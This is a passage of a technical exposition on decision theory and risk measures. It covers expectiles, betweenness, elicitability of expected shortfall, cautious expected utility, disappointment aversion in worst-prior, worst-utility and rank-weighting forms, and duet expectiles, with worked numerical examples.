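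Without the assumption of probabilistic sophistication, the rule that values every act at its worst outcome would be a counterexample. It is a maxmin rule, and it satisfies betweenness because a mixture of two lotteries with the same worst outcome also has that worst outcome. But an act's value under this rule doesn't rise when only its better outcomes improve, whereas a probabilistically sophisticated person strictly prefers such improvements.

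The proof turns the problem into one about distributions:

1. Two lists of utilities with the same distribution have the same value. We can shift and rescale both until they lie in the range of the utility function, so that actual acts have these utilities. Probabilistic sophistication makes the two acts equally good. Constant additivity and positive homogeneity then let us undo the shift and the rescaling.
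2. If two lists of utilities have the same value, so does every mixture of their distributions. Because $P$ has no atoms, an independent event exists with whatever probability the mixture needs, and betweenness for acts applies to it.
3. The functional is now law-invariant, monotone, constant-additive, positively homogeneous and superadditive, and mixtures of equally valued distributions keep their value. By a theorem that Ziegel (2013) proved in *Coherence and elicitability*, only expectiles have all these properties once the worst-outcome rule is excluded.

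### How to rank forecasters

Ziegel's question was about measuring risk, not about choice. Banks commonly measured risk by a quantile of their profits, and in 2012 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, was considering a switch to expected shortfall. Both measures describe a distribution that nobody observes, so a bank has to estimate them and needs a way to decide which of several estimation methods is best.

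The obvious method is to compare forecasts with what happened and average the errors, but the result depends on how one measures error. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset with three forecasters. A statistician knows how the data arise and always reports the true mean for the next day. An optimist always says 5, and a pessimist always says 0.05. Their average errors were:

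| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute error divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 19.24 |

The pessimist scores best on absolute error, and the optimist scores best on relative error. The statistician reports means, which are the best forecasts under only one of these three measures, squared error. The median minimizes expected absolute error, and in this simulation it was less than half the mean.

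A numerical summary of a distribution is elicitable if there is a scoring function $S(x,y)$ of the forecast $x$ and the later outcome $y$ such that, for every distribution considered, the true value of the summary is the only forecast that minimises the expected score. Squared error elicits the mean, and squared error with shortfalls weighted by $1+\beta$ elicits the expectile.

In his 1985 thesis, Kent Osband found that if an elicitable summary has the same value $m$ for two distributions, it also has the value $m$ for any mixture of them. The expected score of any forecast under the mixture is the weighted average of its expected scores under the two distributions. Since $m$ minimizes both, it also minimizes their average and is therefore the best forecast for the mixture. Statisticians call this property convex level sets, because the distributions with the value $m$ form a convex set,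 and it is the same condition as betweenness.

The converse fails for the worst outcome, which has convex level sets but is not elicitable. If a lottery yields $a$ with probability $p > 0$ and a better outcome $b$ otherwise, its worst outcome is $a$, so the forecast $a$ would need a better expected score than $b$ however small $p$ is. In the limit $p = 0$, $a$ would then score at least as well as $b$. But $b$ is certain in that limit, so it has to be the only best forecast.

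### Four papers on one condition

Weber's 2006 theorem derives the zero-level rules from a weak form of time consistency, using convex level sets and some technical conditions. One condition is that some gain makes up for a loss of any size, provided the loss is unlikely enough. For rules that are also positively homogeneous and superadditive, he found the function with two straight pieces that defines the expectile. Ziegel points out that he didn't connect it to the expectiles of econometrics. One of his examples already showed that expected shortfall lacks convex level sets.

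Gneiting drew the consequence for forecasting. If the distributions considered include all those with finitely many outcomes, no scoring function exists for expected shortfall.

Ziegel then asked which of the coherent rules are elicitable. A rule is coherent if it is monotone, constant-additive, positively homogeneous and superadditive. Among law-invariant coherent rules, only expectiles with $\beta\ge0$ remain, and the proof uses none of Weber's technical conditions. It starts from lotteries with two outcomes. If the worse outcome has probability $p$, the rule gives it some weight $w_p$, and convex level sets force

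$$\frac{w_p}{1-w_p}=\frac1C\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

with the same constant $C$ for every $p$. This is the inflation of odds from the worst-case form of expectiled utility, with $1/C=1+\beta$. The rest of the proof shows that $C$ also determines the value of every other lottery. Of all weighted averages of expected shortfalls at different levels, only the mean is elicitable, so Ziegel's result excludes the rule with two thirds of the mean and one third of the worst half. Choquet expected utility does little better: according to *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (2014), only four kinds of rule based on it have convex level sets, including quantiles.

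*Risk Measures with the CxLS property* (Delbaen, Bellini and colleagues, 2014) drops positive homogeneity but keeps concavity. It proves that every concave, law-invariant, monotone and constant-additive rule with convex level sets is a zero-level rule if the function $\ell$ can take the value $-\infty$. This adds rules under which some losses are unacceptable, however unlikely. In one of the paper's examples, an act is acceptable only if its mean is at least zero and it never loses more than 1. The value of an act is then its mean or its worst outcome plus 1, whichever is smaller, so $X$, with utilities 0, 3, 9 and 12, is worth 1. Weber's condition excludes this rule because no gain makes up for even a tiny chance of losing 2.

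### From a flat boundary to two slopes

Using zero-level rules gives a short proof that only expectiles are left and shows what each assumption contributes. A lottery is acceptable if its value is at least zero. With monotonicity and constant additivity, convex level sets imply that mixtures of acceptable lotteries are acceptable and mixtures of unacceptable ones are unacceptable. The two sets are therefore convex and disjoint, so they are separated by a flat boundary, which for lotteries is an equation of the form $\mathbb{E}[\ell(U)]=0$. By constant additivity, the value of any other lottery is the $m$ for which $\mathbb{E}[\ell(U-m)]=0$.

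Now suppose that a lottery which loses $k$ with probability $p$ and gains $a$ otherwise is worth zero. If the rule is positively homogeneous, the lottery with $\lambda k$ and $\lambda a$ is worth zero too. Writing out both equations and dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{\ell(\lambda a)}{\ell(a)}=\frac{\ell(-\lambda k)}{\ell(-k)}.$$

The left side doesn't depend on $k$ and the right side doesn't depend on $a$, so both depend only on $\lambda$. An increasing function with this property is a power on each side of zero. Up to scale,

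$$\ell(x)=x^s\ \text{ for gains},\qquad \ell(x)=-c\,|x|^s\ \text{ for shortfalls},$$

with the same exponent $s$ on both sides.

Superadditivity determines the exponent $s$. For a law-invariant rule, it implies that replacing two outcomes of a lottery with their average never lowers the value, and Delbaen and colleagues use this to show that $\ell$ is concave. For gains, $x^s$ is concave only if $s\le1$, and for shortfalls, $-c|x|^s$ is concave only if $s\ge1$, so $s=1$. Concavity at zero, where the two pieces meet, then requires $c\ge1$, and writing $c=1+\beta$ gives the balance equation.

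Without superadditivity, the other exponents are also allowed. They give the $L^p$-quantiles, with $s=p-1$. The equation $\mathbb{E}[\ell(U-m)]=0$ is linear in the probabilities, so these rules satisfy betweenness for every $p>1$. They are also probabilistically sophisticated and invariant biseparable. But as we saw for $p=3$ and equal weights, such a rule can be neither a minimum nor a maximum of expected utilities. Bellini and colleagues use the $L^p$-quantiles with $p\ne2$ to show that their theorem needs the maxmin (or maxmax) assumption, not just invariant biseparability.

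### Scoring expected shortfall after all

For a few years, elicitability looked like a strong practical reason to replace expected shortfall with an expectile. It became a weaker reason when Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, proved that expected shortfall is elicitable together with the quantile at the same level. A forecaster reports both numbers and receives one score for the pair.

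This is possible because expected shortfall is an ordinary expectation once we know the quantile. At level $p$, define

$$z_q(y)=q-\frac{(q-y)^+}{p}.$$

The expectation of $z_q(U)$ is largest when $q$ is the quantile, and it then equals the expected shortfall. One score that works for a reported quantile $q$ and a reported shortfall $r$ is

$$S(q,r,y)=e^{r}\,\big(r-1-z_q(y)\big).$$

For any $r$, the forecaster minimizes the expected score by choosing $q$ to maximize the expectation of $z_q(U)$, and the true quantile does this. With that $q$, the expected score is lowest when $r$ equals the expected shortfall. The best report is unique if the distribution has a finite mean and only one quantile at that level.

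Researchers already knew that the variance is elicitable together with the mean but not alone. That case is easier, because one can convert the pair into the mean of the outcome and the mean of its square, each of which has its own score. Fissler and Ziegel's result refutes Frongillo and Kash's conjecture that joint scoring generally works only through such a conversion.

Supervisors can therefore rank forecasts of expected shortfall if they also ask for the quantile. Ziegel had already suggested scoring the forecast of the whole distribution instead. Neither solution makes expected shortfall satisfy betweenness as a theory of choice. A preference assigns one value to each lottery, and a person who ranks lotteries by expected shortfall still dislikes tossing a coin between equally good ones. She also has no reason to adopt the attitude to risk that expectiles imply just because they are easy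 to score.

### What betweenness leaves out

The two characterisations reach the same rule from different assumptions:

| | Disappointment hedging | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed besides probabilistic sophistication | Invariant biseparability | A minimum or maximum over probabilities |
| Reference probability | No atoms, or equally likely states | No atoms |
| How acts combine | Averaging in every state | An independent random choice |
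| What determines the sign of $\beta$ | The axiom | Whether the rule is a minimum or a maximum |

Bellini and colleagues show that, on a space without atoms, disappointment hedging is equivalent to ambiguity hedging and betweenness together, for preferences that are probabilistically sophisticated and invariant biseparable. So betweenness is only part of disappointment hedging, and that part requires neither disappointment aversion nor elation seeking. A person with $\beta=-1/2$, who seeks elation, satisfies betweenness, as does an expected-utility maximiser. The entropic rule also satisfies it, although it does not treat outcomes below the act's value separately. Bellini and colleagues call the axiom's content in terms of disappointment and elation "unclear".

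In the proof, betweenness and constant additivity make each outcome count through its distance from the value of the whole act. Positive homogeneity makes the weight on each side of that value a power of the distance, and ambiguity hedging turns the powers into straight lines, with the steeper line for outcomes below the value. Disappointment aversion appears only when all four conditions hold. Someone can't tell whether she is disappointment-averse by asking whether she minds a coin toss between equally good options.

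An advantage of betweenness is that we can apply it without first finding out which outcomes disappoint a person. It also applies to lotteries, where Gul and Pesendorfer show that, within their Lorenz family, only Gul's model satisfies both betweenness and first-order risk aversion. To apply it to acts, however, we must know which events are independent, and this depends on $P$. Disappointment hedging refers only to the person's rankings of acts and outcomes, so we can state it before we know whether she has a reference probability.

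## Three ways to write the same rule: worst prior, worst utility, worst probability weighting

For $\beta\ge0$, expectiled utility is an act's lowest expected utility across the reference probability $P$ and every prior obtained from $P$ by multiplying the odds of one event by $1+\beta$. This formula can be read as caution about the prior. Two other formulas give the same values while keeping the prior fixed at $P$. One takes the worst case over utility functions, and the other over ways of weighting outcomes by their rank. With $P$ fixed, an act's value depends only on its lottery, so we can work with lotteries.

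### Doubt about one's own tastes

Suppose someone has to say what an even chance of 10,000 dollars or nothing is worth to her. Any answer between 3500 and 4500 dollars seems plausible, and to be safe she says 3500. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2015), in *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect*, use this example to explain their model. A cautious expected-utility maximiser has a set $\mathcal{W}$ of increasing utility functions. She works out the certainty equivalent of a lottery $F$ under each of them and takes the lowest:

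$$V(F)=\inf_{w\in\mathcal{W}}\ w^{-1}\big(\mathbb{E}_F[w]\big).$$

A sure amount has the same certainty equivalent under every utility function, so caution lowers the value of risky prospects only. This is why the formula compares certainty equivalents and not expected utilities.

Two utility functions are enough to produce the common-ratio paradox. The example in the 2015 paper uses $-e^{-0.0002x}$ and $x^{0.8}$, which give these certainty equivalents in euros:

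| Utility function | 3000 for sure | 80% chance of 4000 | 25% chance of 3000 | 20% chance of 4000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 3000 | 2904 | 598 | 583 |
| Power | 3000 | 3026 | 530 | 535 |
| Lower of the two | 3000 | 2904 | 530 | 535 |

Under either function alone, the person makes the same kind of choice in both pairs. If she values each option by the lower of its two certainty equivalents, she takes the sure 3000 in the first pair and the 20% chance of 4000 in the second. The exponential function is more risk-averse than the power function above 1000 euros and less risk-averse below.

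The model's main axiom is negative certainty independence, which Dillenberger introduced in 2010. For all lotteries $F$ and $G$, every sure outcome $x$ and every $\lambda$ between 0 and 1,

$$F\succsim x\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \lambda F+(1-\lambda)G\ \succsim\ \lambda x+(1-\lambda)G.$$

The axiom says that if a person doesn't prefer a sure outcome to a lottery, she also won't prefer it when both are mixed with the same third option, since the outcome is then no longer certain. It does allow her to prefer the sure outcome on its own but the lottery in the mixture. For example, a person with $\beta=1$ values the act $X$, with equally likely utilities 0, 3, 9 and 12, at 4.5, so she prefers a sure utility of 5. Now suppose she gets her chosen option only with probability 1/2, and otherwise gets a utility of 12. The mixture with $X$ is worth 7.5 and the mixture with the sure 5 is worth about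 7.33, so she now prefers the mixture with $X$.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that a complete, transitive and continuous preference that ranks higher sure amounts above lower ones satisfies this axiom if and only if it has a cautious expected-utility form. Their proof uses the rankings that survive every mixture of both options with a third lottery, which we will call firm. Firm rankings satisfy the independence axiom of expected utility, but they leave some pairs unranked. An earlier theorem on incomplete preferences then gives a set $\mathcal{W}$ such that $F$ is firmly at least as good as another lottery exactly when every $w$ in $\mathcal{W}$ gives $F$ at least as high an expected utility. By negative certainty independence, if $F$ is at least as good as a sure $x$, it is firmly so. So $F$ is at least as good as $x$ exactly when its certainty equivalent under every $w$ is at least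 $x$. The highest such $x$, which is the preference's own certainty equivalent for $F$, is therefore the lowest of these certainty equivalents.

In the drawing of lotteries over three outcomes, the axiom requires the indifference curve through the sure middle outcome to be straight and at least as steep as any other. The person with $\beta=1$ satisfies this, since their indifference curves are straight lines and the slope peaks at 2 on the line through the middle outcome.

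### Disappointment aversion as a worst utility

Since disappointment-averse preferences satisfy the axiom, some set of utility functions must represent them. In their 2020 paper, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that the functions in Gul's own equation will do. Take his adjusted utility $k_v$ and replace the unknown value $v$ by a fixed number $s$. The result is an ordinary utility function with a kink: measured against $u$, it has slope 1 up to $s$ and slope $1/(1+\beta)$ beyond. For $\beta>0$ the preference has the explicit form

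$$V(F)=\min_s\ k_s^{-1}\big(\mathbb{E}_F[k_s]\big),$$

and for $\beta<0$ the minimum becomes a maximum. If $X$ pays 0, 3, 9 or 12 euros, utility is linear in money and $\beta=1$, different kinks give the following results:

| Kink at | Adjusted utilities | Average | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1.5, 4.5, 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 0, 3, 6, 7.5 | 4.125 | 5.25 |
| 4.5 | 0, 3, 6.75, 8.25 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
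| 6 | 0, 3, 7.5, 9 | 4.875 | 4.875 |
| 12 | 0, 3, 9, 12 | 6 | 6 |

With the kink at 3, for instance, the average is 4.125, and the sure payoff with that adjusted utility is 5.25, because $(5.25+3)/2=4.125$.

The minimum occurs when the kink is at the value itself, for the same reason that limited Nature's choice of probabilities. Let $w$ be any increasing function of utility whose steepest slope is at most $1+\beta$ times its flattest slope $m$. Gains above $v$ then raise $w$ by at least $m$ per unit, and shortfalls lower it by at most $(1+\beta)m$ per unit. Hence

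$$\mathbb{E}[w(U)]-w(v)\ \ge\ m\,\mathbb{E}[(U-v)^+]-(1+\beta)\,m\,\mathbb{E}[(v-U)^+]=0,$$

by the balance equation. No such function gives a certainty equivalent below $v$, and $k_v$ gives exactly $v$. In the Hilbert ball, $1+\beta$ limits the ratio between the densities of any two states. Here it limits the ratio between the slopes of the utility function at any two levels.

Many sets of utilities represent the same choices. Adding a function that is less risk-averse than one already in the set doesn't change the choices. Neither does adding averages of functions in the set, if we scale every function to run from 0 at the worst prize to 1 at the best. The 2015 paper shows that there is a smallest closed convex set that represents the choices. For a disappointment-averse person, it contains exactly the increasing concave functions of $u$ that meet the limit on slopes.

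The 2020 formula extends to other preferences that satisfy betweenness. Each has one adjusted utility for every level of value, and the lowest certainty equivalent over these utilities represents the preference if and only if the preference satisfies negative certainty independence. In one of the paper's examples, prizes lie between 0 and 1, and a gain from $s$ to $x$ counts as $x(x-s)$ instead of $x-s$. A person with these preferences values an even chance of 1 or nothing at 1/2, as if $\beta$ were 0, and an even chance of 1/2 or nothing at 1/6, as if $\beta$ were 1, so she is more averse to disappointment when the prizes are small.

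### The worst weighting of ranks

Rank-dependent utility keeps one utility function and one prior but gives outcomes more or less weight according to their rank within the lottery. Suppose a person multiplies the odds of the worst fraction $p$ of outcomes by $1+\beta$. If $\mathrm{ES}_p$ is the expected shortfall at level $p$, she values the lottery at

$$R_p(U)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[U]+\beta p\,\mathrm{ES}_p(U)}{1+\beta p}.$$

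Gul and Pesendorfer prove that a disappointment-averse person's value is the lowest of these numbers over all $p$ from 0 to 1. A short proof starts from the equation $v=\mathbb{E}[U]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}[(v-U)^+]$. The worst fraction $p$ of outcomes can't contribute more than the total expected shortfall from $v$, so

$$p\,(v-\mathrm{ES}_p)\le\mathbb{E}[(v-U)^+].$$

Multiplying by $\beta$ and substituting $\mathbb{E}[U]-v$ for the right side gives $\mathbb{E}[U]+\beta p\,\mathrm{ES}_p\ge(1+\beta p)\,v$, so $R_p\ge v$. $R_p$ equals $v$ when the worst fraction $p$ consists of exactly the disappointing outcomes.

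There are three ways to divide the outcomes of $X$ into disappointing ones and the rest. With $\beta=1$, treating the worst quarter as disappointing gives $6/1.25=4.8$, since that quarter averages 0. Treating the worst half as disappointing, with an average of 1.5, gives $(6+0.75)/1.5=4.5$. Treating the worst three quarters as disappointing, with an average of 4, gives $9/1.75\approx5.14$.

Gul and Pesendorfer write the result in the language of income inequality. A Lorenz curve shows what share of total income the poorest fraction $p$ of a population receives. They draw it for utility, with the utility of the worst possible prize set to zero, so that $L(p)=p\,\mathrm{ES}_p/\mathbb{E}[U]$. The value becomes

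$$v=\mathbb{E}[U]\cdot\min_p\frac{1+\beta L(p)}{1+\beta p}.$$

They call the second factor a generalised Gini discount. The worst half of $X$ supplies one eighth of its total utility, so the discount is $1.125/1.5=0.75$, and three quarters of 6 is 4.5. The name refers to Sheshinski's 1972 welfare measure, which multiplies average income by one minus the Gini index. For four people with incomes of 0, 3, 9 and 12, the Gini index is 0.4375 and the measure is 3.375.

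The discount can also be read off a graph of the Lorenz curve. The fraction in the formula is the slope of the line from $(-1/\beta,-1/\beta)$ to a point on the curve, so the discount is the smallest such slope. As $\beta$ grows, the starting point moves up the diagonal towards the origin and the smallest slope falls.

### Certainty independence without states

In Lorenz expected utility, the general theory, a lottery's value is its expected utility times a discount that depends only on the Lorenz curve. The main axiom is Gilboa and Schmeidler's certainty independence, adapted to pure risk. Lotteries have no states, so one can't average a lottery with a sure prize state by state. Gul and Pesendorfer instead replace each prize with the certainty equivalent of a two-outcome lottery between that prize and a fixed prize $x$.

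For someone with $\beta=1$, a lottery between $x$ and a better prize has a utility halfway between the two when the chance of the better prize is 2/3. If the other prize is worse than $x$, a 1/3 chance of it is enough. The replacement therefore uses one probability for prizes above $x$ and another for prizes below. With these probabilities, if $x$ has a utility of 6, prizes with utilities 0, 3, 9 and 12 are replaced by prizes with utilities 3, 4.5, 7.5 and 9. The axiom requires that for each probability used for the better prizes, there is a matching probability for the worse prizes such that, for every $x$, the replacement preserves the ranking of any two lotteries. A complete, transitive, continuous and monotone preference satisfies the axiom if and only if it has a Lorenz expected-utility form.

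Adding a sure amount moves the Lorenz curve towards the diagonal, and the discount moves towards 1 in the same proportion. Adding 6 to every outcome of $X$ doubles the mean to 12 and raises the discount from 0.75 to 0.875, halfway to 1. The value is then 10.5, as constant additivity requires.

A further axiom, a preference for hedging, turns the value into a minimum over a set of weighting functions. But this axiom mixes lotteries in rank order, the worst outcomes with the worst and the best with the best, so it does not cover acts that offset each other. The class therefore includes some optimistic rules. One of them adds two thirds of the mean to one third of the average of the best half, and is a minimum over a single weighting function. It values both $X$ and its mirror image $Z$ at 7.5 but an equal mix of the two at only 6, so it has no worst-prior form. The weightings for $\beta\ge0$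 all put extra weight on bad outcomes, and Bellini and colleagues point out that one can rewrite Gul and Pesendorfer's minimum as the worst-prior formula.

Pesendorfer's *Rank Dependent Disappointment Aversion* describes an extension in which a person has a utility function, a weighting function and $\beta\ge0$. Setting $\beta=0$ gives rank-dependent utility, and leaving the probabilities undistorted gives Gul's model. A preference is Allais-prone if mixing each of two lotteries with the worst prize can move the person towards the riskier one but never towards the safer one. In the extension, this holds exactly when the weighting function is a convex power function and either $\beta$ is positive or the weighting function is strictly convex.

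### Small gambles

Consider an even chance of gaining or losing a utility of $\varepsilon$. The balance equation $\varepsilon-v=(1+\beta)(v+\varepsilon)$ gives

$$v=-\frac{\beta\,\varepsilon}{2+\beta}.$$

With $\beta=1$, the gamble costs a third of the stake, however small the stake is. Risk aversion is called first-order when the cost is proportional to $\varepsilon$, a term that goes back to Segal and Spivak (1990), *First order versus second order risk aversion*. Epstein and Zin (1990) explain in *'First-order' risk aversion* that under expected utility with a smooth utility function, the cost of a small risk is proportional to its variance, and hence to $\varepsilon^2$.

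In the worst-prior form, small gambles are costly because the chance of losing shifts from 1/2 to $(1+\beta)/(2+\beta)$, whatever the stakes. In the worst-utility form, they are costly because the utility functions have kinks. A single utility function with a kink at 100 euros would make small gambles costly only for someone who owns about 100 euros. The set for disappointment aversion has a kink at every level of wealth, so small gambles are costly at every level. The exponential and power functions have no kinks, and the person who uses both has only second-order risk aversion at any positive level of wealth. Negative certainty independence therefore doesn't imply first-order risk aversion.

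In Lorenz expected utility, a person's ranking of lotteries within any narrow range of prizes determines the discount for all lotteries. In the October 2023 draft, betweenness and the hedging axiom distinguish Gul's model from the rest of this family. A later manuscript, which Pesendorfer lists as *Lorenz Expected Utility and First Order Risk Aversion* (January 2026), uses first-order risk aversion instead of hedging.

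### Portfolios, comparisons and calculations

First-order risk aversion can lead a person to invest nothing in a favourable asset. Suppose she has 100 euros and logarithmic utility, and can invest in an asset that gains 20% or loses 15% with equal probability. Cash earns nothing, and she can't borrow. With $\beta=0$ she invests about 83 euros, and with $\beta=0.2$ about 30. When $\beta$ is $1/3$ or more she invests nothing, because a 20% gain no longer outweighs a 15% loss weighted by $1+\beta$. An expected-utility maximiser with smooth utility would always invest something in an asset with a positive average return.

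The worst-utility form is the most helpful one for such problems. Ordinary calculus often fails because the value of a lottery is not a differentiable function of its probabilities. But the value is a minimum over utility functions, so Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues can apply a minimax theorem to swap the order of the person's maximisation and the minimisation over utilities. If the available lotteries form a convex, compact set, her best choice is also optimal for an expected-utility maximiser whose utility is some average of the kinked functions. That utility is at least as concave as $u$, so known results about greater risk aversion carry over. In the example, investing 30 euros is also optimal for an expected-utility maximiser whose logarithmic utility has a kink at the value of that portfolio. The 2020 paper uses the same method to show that a disappointment-averse sender who discloses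 information to influence someone reveals less of it.

The same form separates two reasons why one person may be more cautious than another: their utility functions may differ, or their values of $\beta$ may. For every $\beta\ge0$, a sure prize is firmly at least as good as a lottery exactly when its utility is at least the lottery's expected utility. A sure 6 is therefore firmly at least as good as $X$ for everyone with $\beta\ge0$. A sure 5 beats $X$ on its own if $\beta$ exceeds 4/7, but not firmly, because some mixture reverses the ranking. So if two people agree on which sure prizes firmly beat which lotteries, they have the same utility function up to scale. If one of them also chooses the sure prize whenever the other does, she has at least as high a $\beta$.

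The weighting form is the simplest for calculation. We sort the outcomes once, compute the Lorenz curve, and use it for every $\beta$. $R_p$ only rises or only falls between neighbouring corners of the curve, so with $n$ outcomes we need to check just the $n-1$ corners inside it. The worst-prior form is better for choosing a hedge because it shows the states in which extra utility would help most.

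### Why choices can't tell them apart

All three formulas rank every pair of lotteries the same way, so choices that obey Gul's rule can't be evidence for one account of the caution over another. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2020) suggest that people more plausibly decide by taking a cautious minimum than by solving an implicit equation. They add that this argument goes beyond behaviour.

Choices can't even show that the person had complete preferences to begin with. Suppose she has only the firm rankings, and chooses the sure prize whenever she can't rank it against a lottery. The 2015 paper proves that exactly one complete preference extends her rankings in this way, and that it is cautious expected utility with the same set of utilities, so she chooses as someone with that complete preference would.

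Departures from Gul's rule would be more informative, because the three formulas belong to different families:

| Rule | Worst prior | Worst utility | Worst weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectiled utility, $\beta>0$ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two thirds mean, one third worst half | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lower of the exponential and power certainty equivalents | No | Yes | No |
| Two thirds mean, one third best half | No | No | Yes |

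The second and fourth rules are rank-dependent, and Dillenberger showed that a rank-dependent rule satisfies negative certainty independence only if it is expected utility. The third rule is expected utility with the power function when all prizes are below 1000 euros. A worst-prior or worst-weighting rule that is also expected utility with this function below 1000 euros could not distort the probabilities of any two-outcome lottery, even at higher stakes, so it could not produce the common-ratio paradox.

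## Dropping the single reference probability

The worst-prior, worst-utility and worst-weighting forms all start from one probability $P$. A person who follows any of them values the act $X$, with utilities 0, 3, 9 and 12 in four equally likely states, the same as its reversal $Z$. When Bellini and colleagues (2024) drop the assumption of probabilistic sophistication but keep the aversion to shared disappointments, two probabilities replace $P$.

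### One probability for gains and one for shortfalls

Suppose that there are at least four states and that acts pay utilities. The theorem uses strict monotonicity, continuity and, as its main axiom, aversion to shared disappointments in the version for sums. None of these conditions mentions a probability. A preference satisfies all three if and only if there are two probabilities $P$ and $Q$ and a weight $\alpha$, above 0 and at most 1/2, such that the value of each act is the solution $v$ of

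$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}^{P}[(U-v)^+]=(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}^{Q}[(v-U)^+],\qquad\text{with } 0<\alpha P\le(1-\alpha)Q\text{ in every state.}$$

$P$, $Q$ and $\alpha$ are unique. Bellini and colleagues call the value a duet expectile. When $P=Q$ it is the ordinary expectile with $\alpha=1/(2+\beta)$.

Take $\alpha=1/3$, let $P$ give each of four states 1/4, and let $Q$ give them 0.4, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.15. Expected gains under $P$ must then be twice expected shortfalls under $Q$. We can still solve the equation by guessing which states disappoint. For $X$ these are states 1 and 2, and for $Z$ they are states 3 and 4:

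$$v_X=\frac{2(0.4\cdot0+0.3\cdot3)+\frac14(9+12)}{2\cdot0.7+\frac12}\approx3.71,\qquad v_Z=\frac{\frac14(12+9)+2(0.15\cdot3+0.15\cdot0)}{\frac12+2\cdot0.3}\approx5.59.$$

The two acts have the same distribution under $P$, but this person would give up almost 1.9 units of utility to hold $Z$ instead of $X$. Only acts that have the same distribution under both $P$ and $Q$ are sure to have the same value.

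Small bets show why choices determine all three parameters. Consider a bet that gains 1 in state $i$, loses $f$ in state $j$ and pays nothing otherwise. It is worth zero when

$$f=\frac{\alpha P(i)}{(1-\alpha)Q(j)}.$$

The person in the example accepts a loss of up to 0.83 in state 3 for a gain of 1 in state 1, but a loss of only up to 0.31 in state 1 for a gain of 1 in state 3. With three or more states, such bets determine $\alpha P$ and $(1-\alpha)Q$ up to a common factor. Since $P$ and $Q$ each sum to one, this determines $P$, $Q$ and $\alpha$.

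### The priors behind the rule

The condition $\alpha P\le(1-\alpha)Q$ means that every state gets at least as much weight when its outcome disappoints as when it doesn't. In the example, disappointment multiplies the weights of the four states by 3.2, 2.4, 1.2 and 1.2. For an ordinary expectile with $\beta=1$, the factor is 2 in every state.

The same condition makes the duet expectile a worst-case expectation. The set of priors contains every probability $R$ for which some positive number $\lambda$ satisfies

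$$\lambda\,\alpha P\ \le\ R\ \le\ \lambda\,(1-\alpha)Q$$

in every state. This is the band that appeared for the ordinary expectile, except that $P$ now sets its lower edge and $Q$ its upper edge. If the condition failed in some state, the lower edge there would lie above the upper one and the set would be empty. When $P=Q$, the set is the Hilbert ball. The worst prior for $X$ gives the states probabilities of about 0.42, 0.32, 0.13 and 0.13, and the worst prior for $Z$ gives them 0.23, 0.23, 0.27 and 0.27.

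An act's value is at most its expected utility under $P$ and at most its expected utility under $Q$. These expected utilities are 6 and 4.05 for $X$, and 6 and 7.95 for $Z$. Bellini and colleagues prove that, for a strictly monotone duet expectile, each of these two limits alone is equivalent to ambiguity hedging, and to the condition on the weights together with $\alpha\le1/2$.

For $\alpha$ below 1/2, we can also write the value as expected utility minus a penalty:

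$$v=\mathbb{E}^{P}[U]-\frac{1-2\alpha}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}^{T}[(v-U)^+],\qquad T=\frac{(1-\alpha)Q-\alpha P}{1-2\alpha}.$$

In the example, the factor before the penalty is 1, and $T$ assigns the states probabilities 0.55, 0.35, 0.05 and 0.05. The penalty for $X$ is 2.29, which reduces 6 to 3.71. This form explains why the person with the duet expectile prefers one act to another whenever every risk-averse expected-utility maximiser does so under both $P$ and $T$. Bellini and colleagues give a counterexample showing that this can fail if $Q$ replaces $T$.

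The penalty form also casts some doubt on their interpretation, in which $P$ and $Q$ are both subjective probabilities, one for elating events and one for disappointing events. The same choices could come from a person whose only belief is $P$ and who minds falling short much more in states 1 and 2 than in the others. For example, she may mind a failed climb more in a light week, when she has no excuse. The theorem identifies $P$ and $Q$ uniquely, but it doesn't establish whether $Q$ describes her beliefs or how much she minds falling short in each state.

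### Where the theorem needs its assumptions

The proof follows the one for a single probability but cannot rely on swapping equally likely states. Only the small bets above connect the groups of acts that disappoint in the same states, and the connection is tight enough only if some acts have two states that disappoint and two that do not, which requires four states.

With three states the theorem is false. Bellini and colleagues construct a rule that amounts to taking the lowest expected payoff over the three probabilities

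$$\left(\tfrac15,\tfrac25,\tfrac25\right),\qquad\left(\tfrac14,\tfrac12,\tfrac14\right),\qquad\left(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13\right).$$

It is continuous and strictly monotone. Acts that disappoint in the same states always share a worst-case probability, so their values add up, and the rule satisfies the main axiom. To see that it isn't a duet expectile, look at the largest loss it accepts in return for a gain of 1:

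| Gain of 1 in | Loss in state 1 | Loss in state 2 | Loss in state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | – | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| State 2 | 1 | – | 1 |
| State 3 | 1 | 1/2 | – |

For a duet expectile, the acceptable losses in each row would be inversely proportional to $Q$. The first row then requires $Q(2)=Q(3)$ and the second requires $Q(1)=Q(3)$, but the third requires $Q(2)=2\,Q(1)$.

The same rule shows why monotonicity has to be strict. If we add one or more states to the original three, and the person ignores what happens in them, a better outcome still never makes an act worse for her. She also satisfies continuity and the main axiom, but no duet expectile represents her choices. Strict monotonicity excludes her because she doesn't care about improvements in the added states.

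Infinite spaces require one more condition, which Bellini and colleagues call weak monotone continuity. For any loss, however large, and any sequence of events that shrinks to nothing, some act that incurs the loss on one of those events and pays 1 everywhere else must be better than a sure zero. This ensures that the probabilities $P$ and $Q$ assign to the events also shrink to zero. The theorem also assumes a given probability without atoms and a further technical property of the space, but it uses the given probability only to determine which events are negligible, and $P$ and $Q$ still come from the person's choices.

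### Event independence and Ellsberg's other urn

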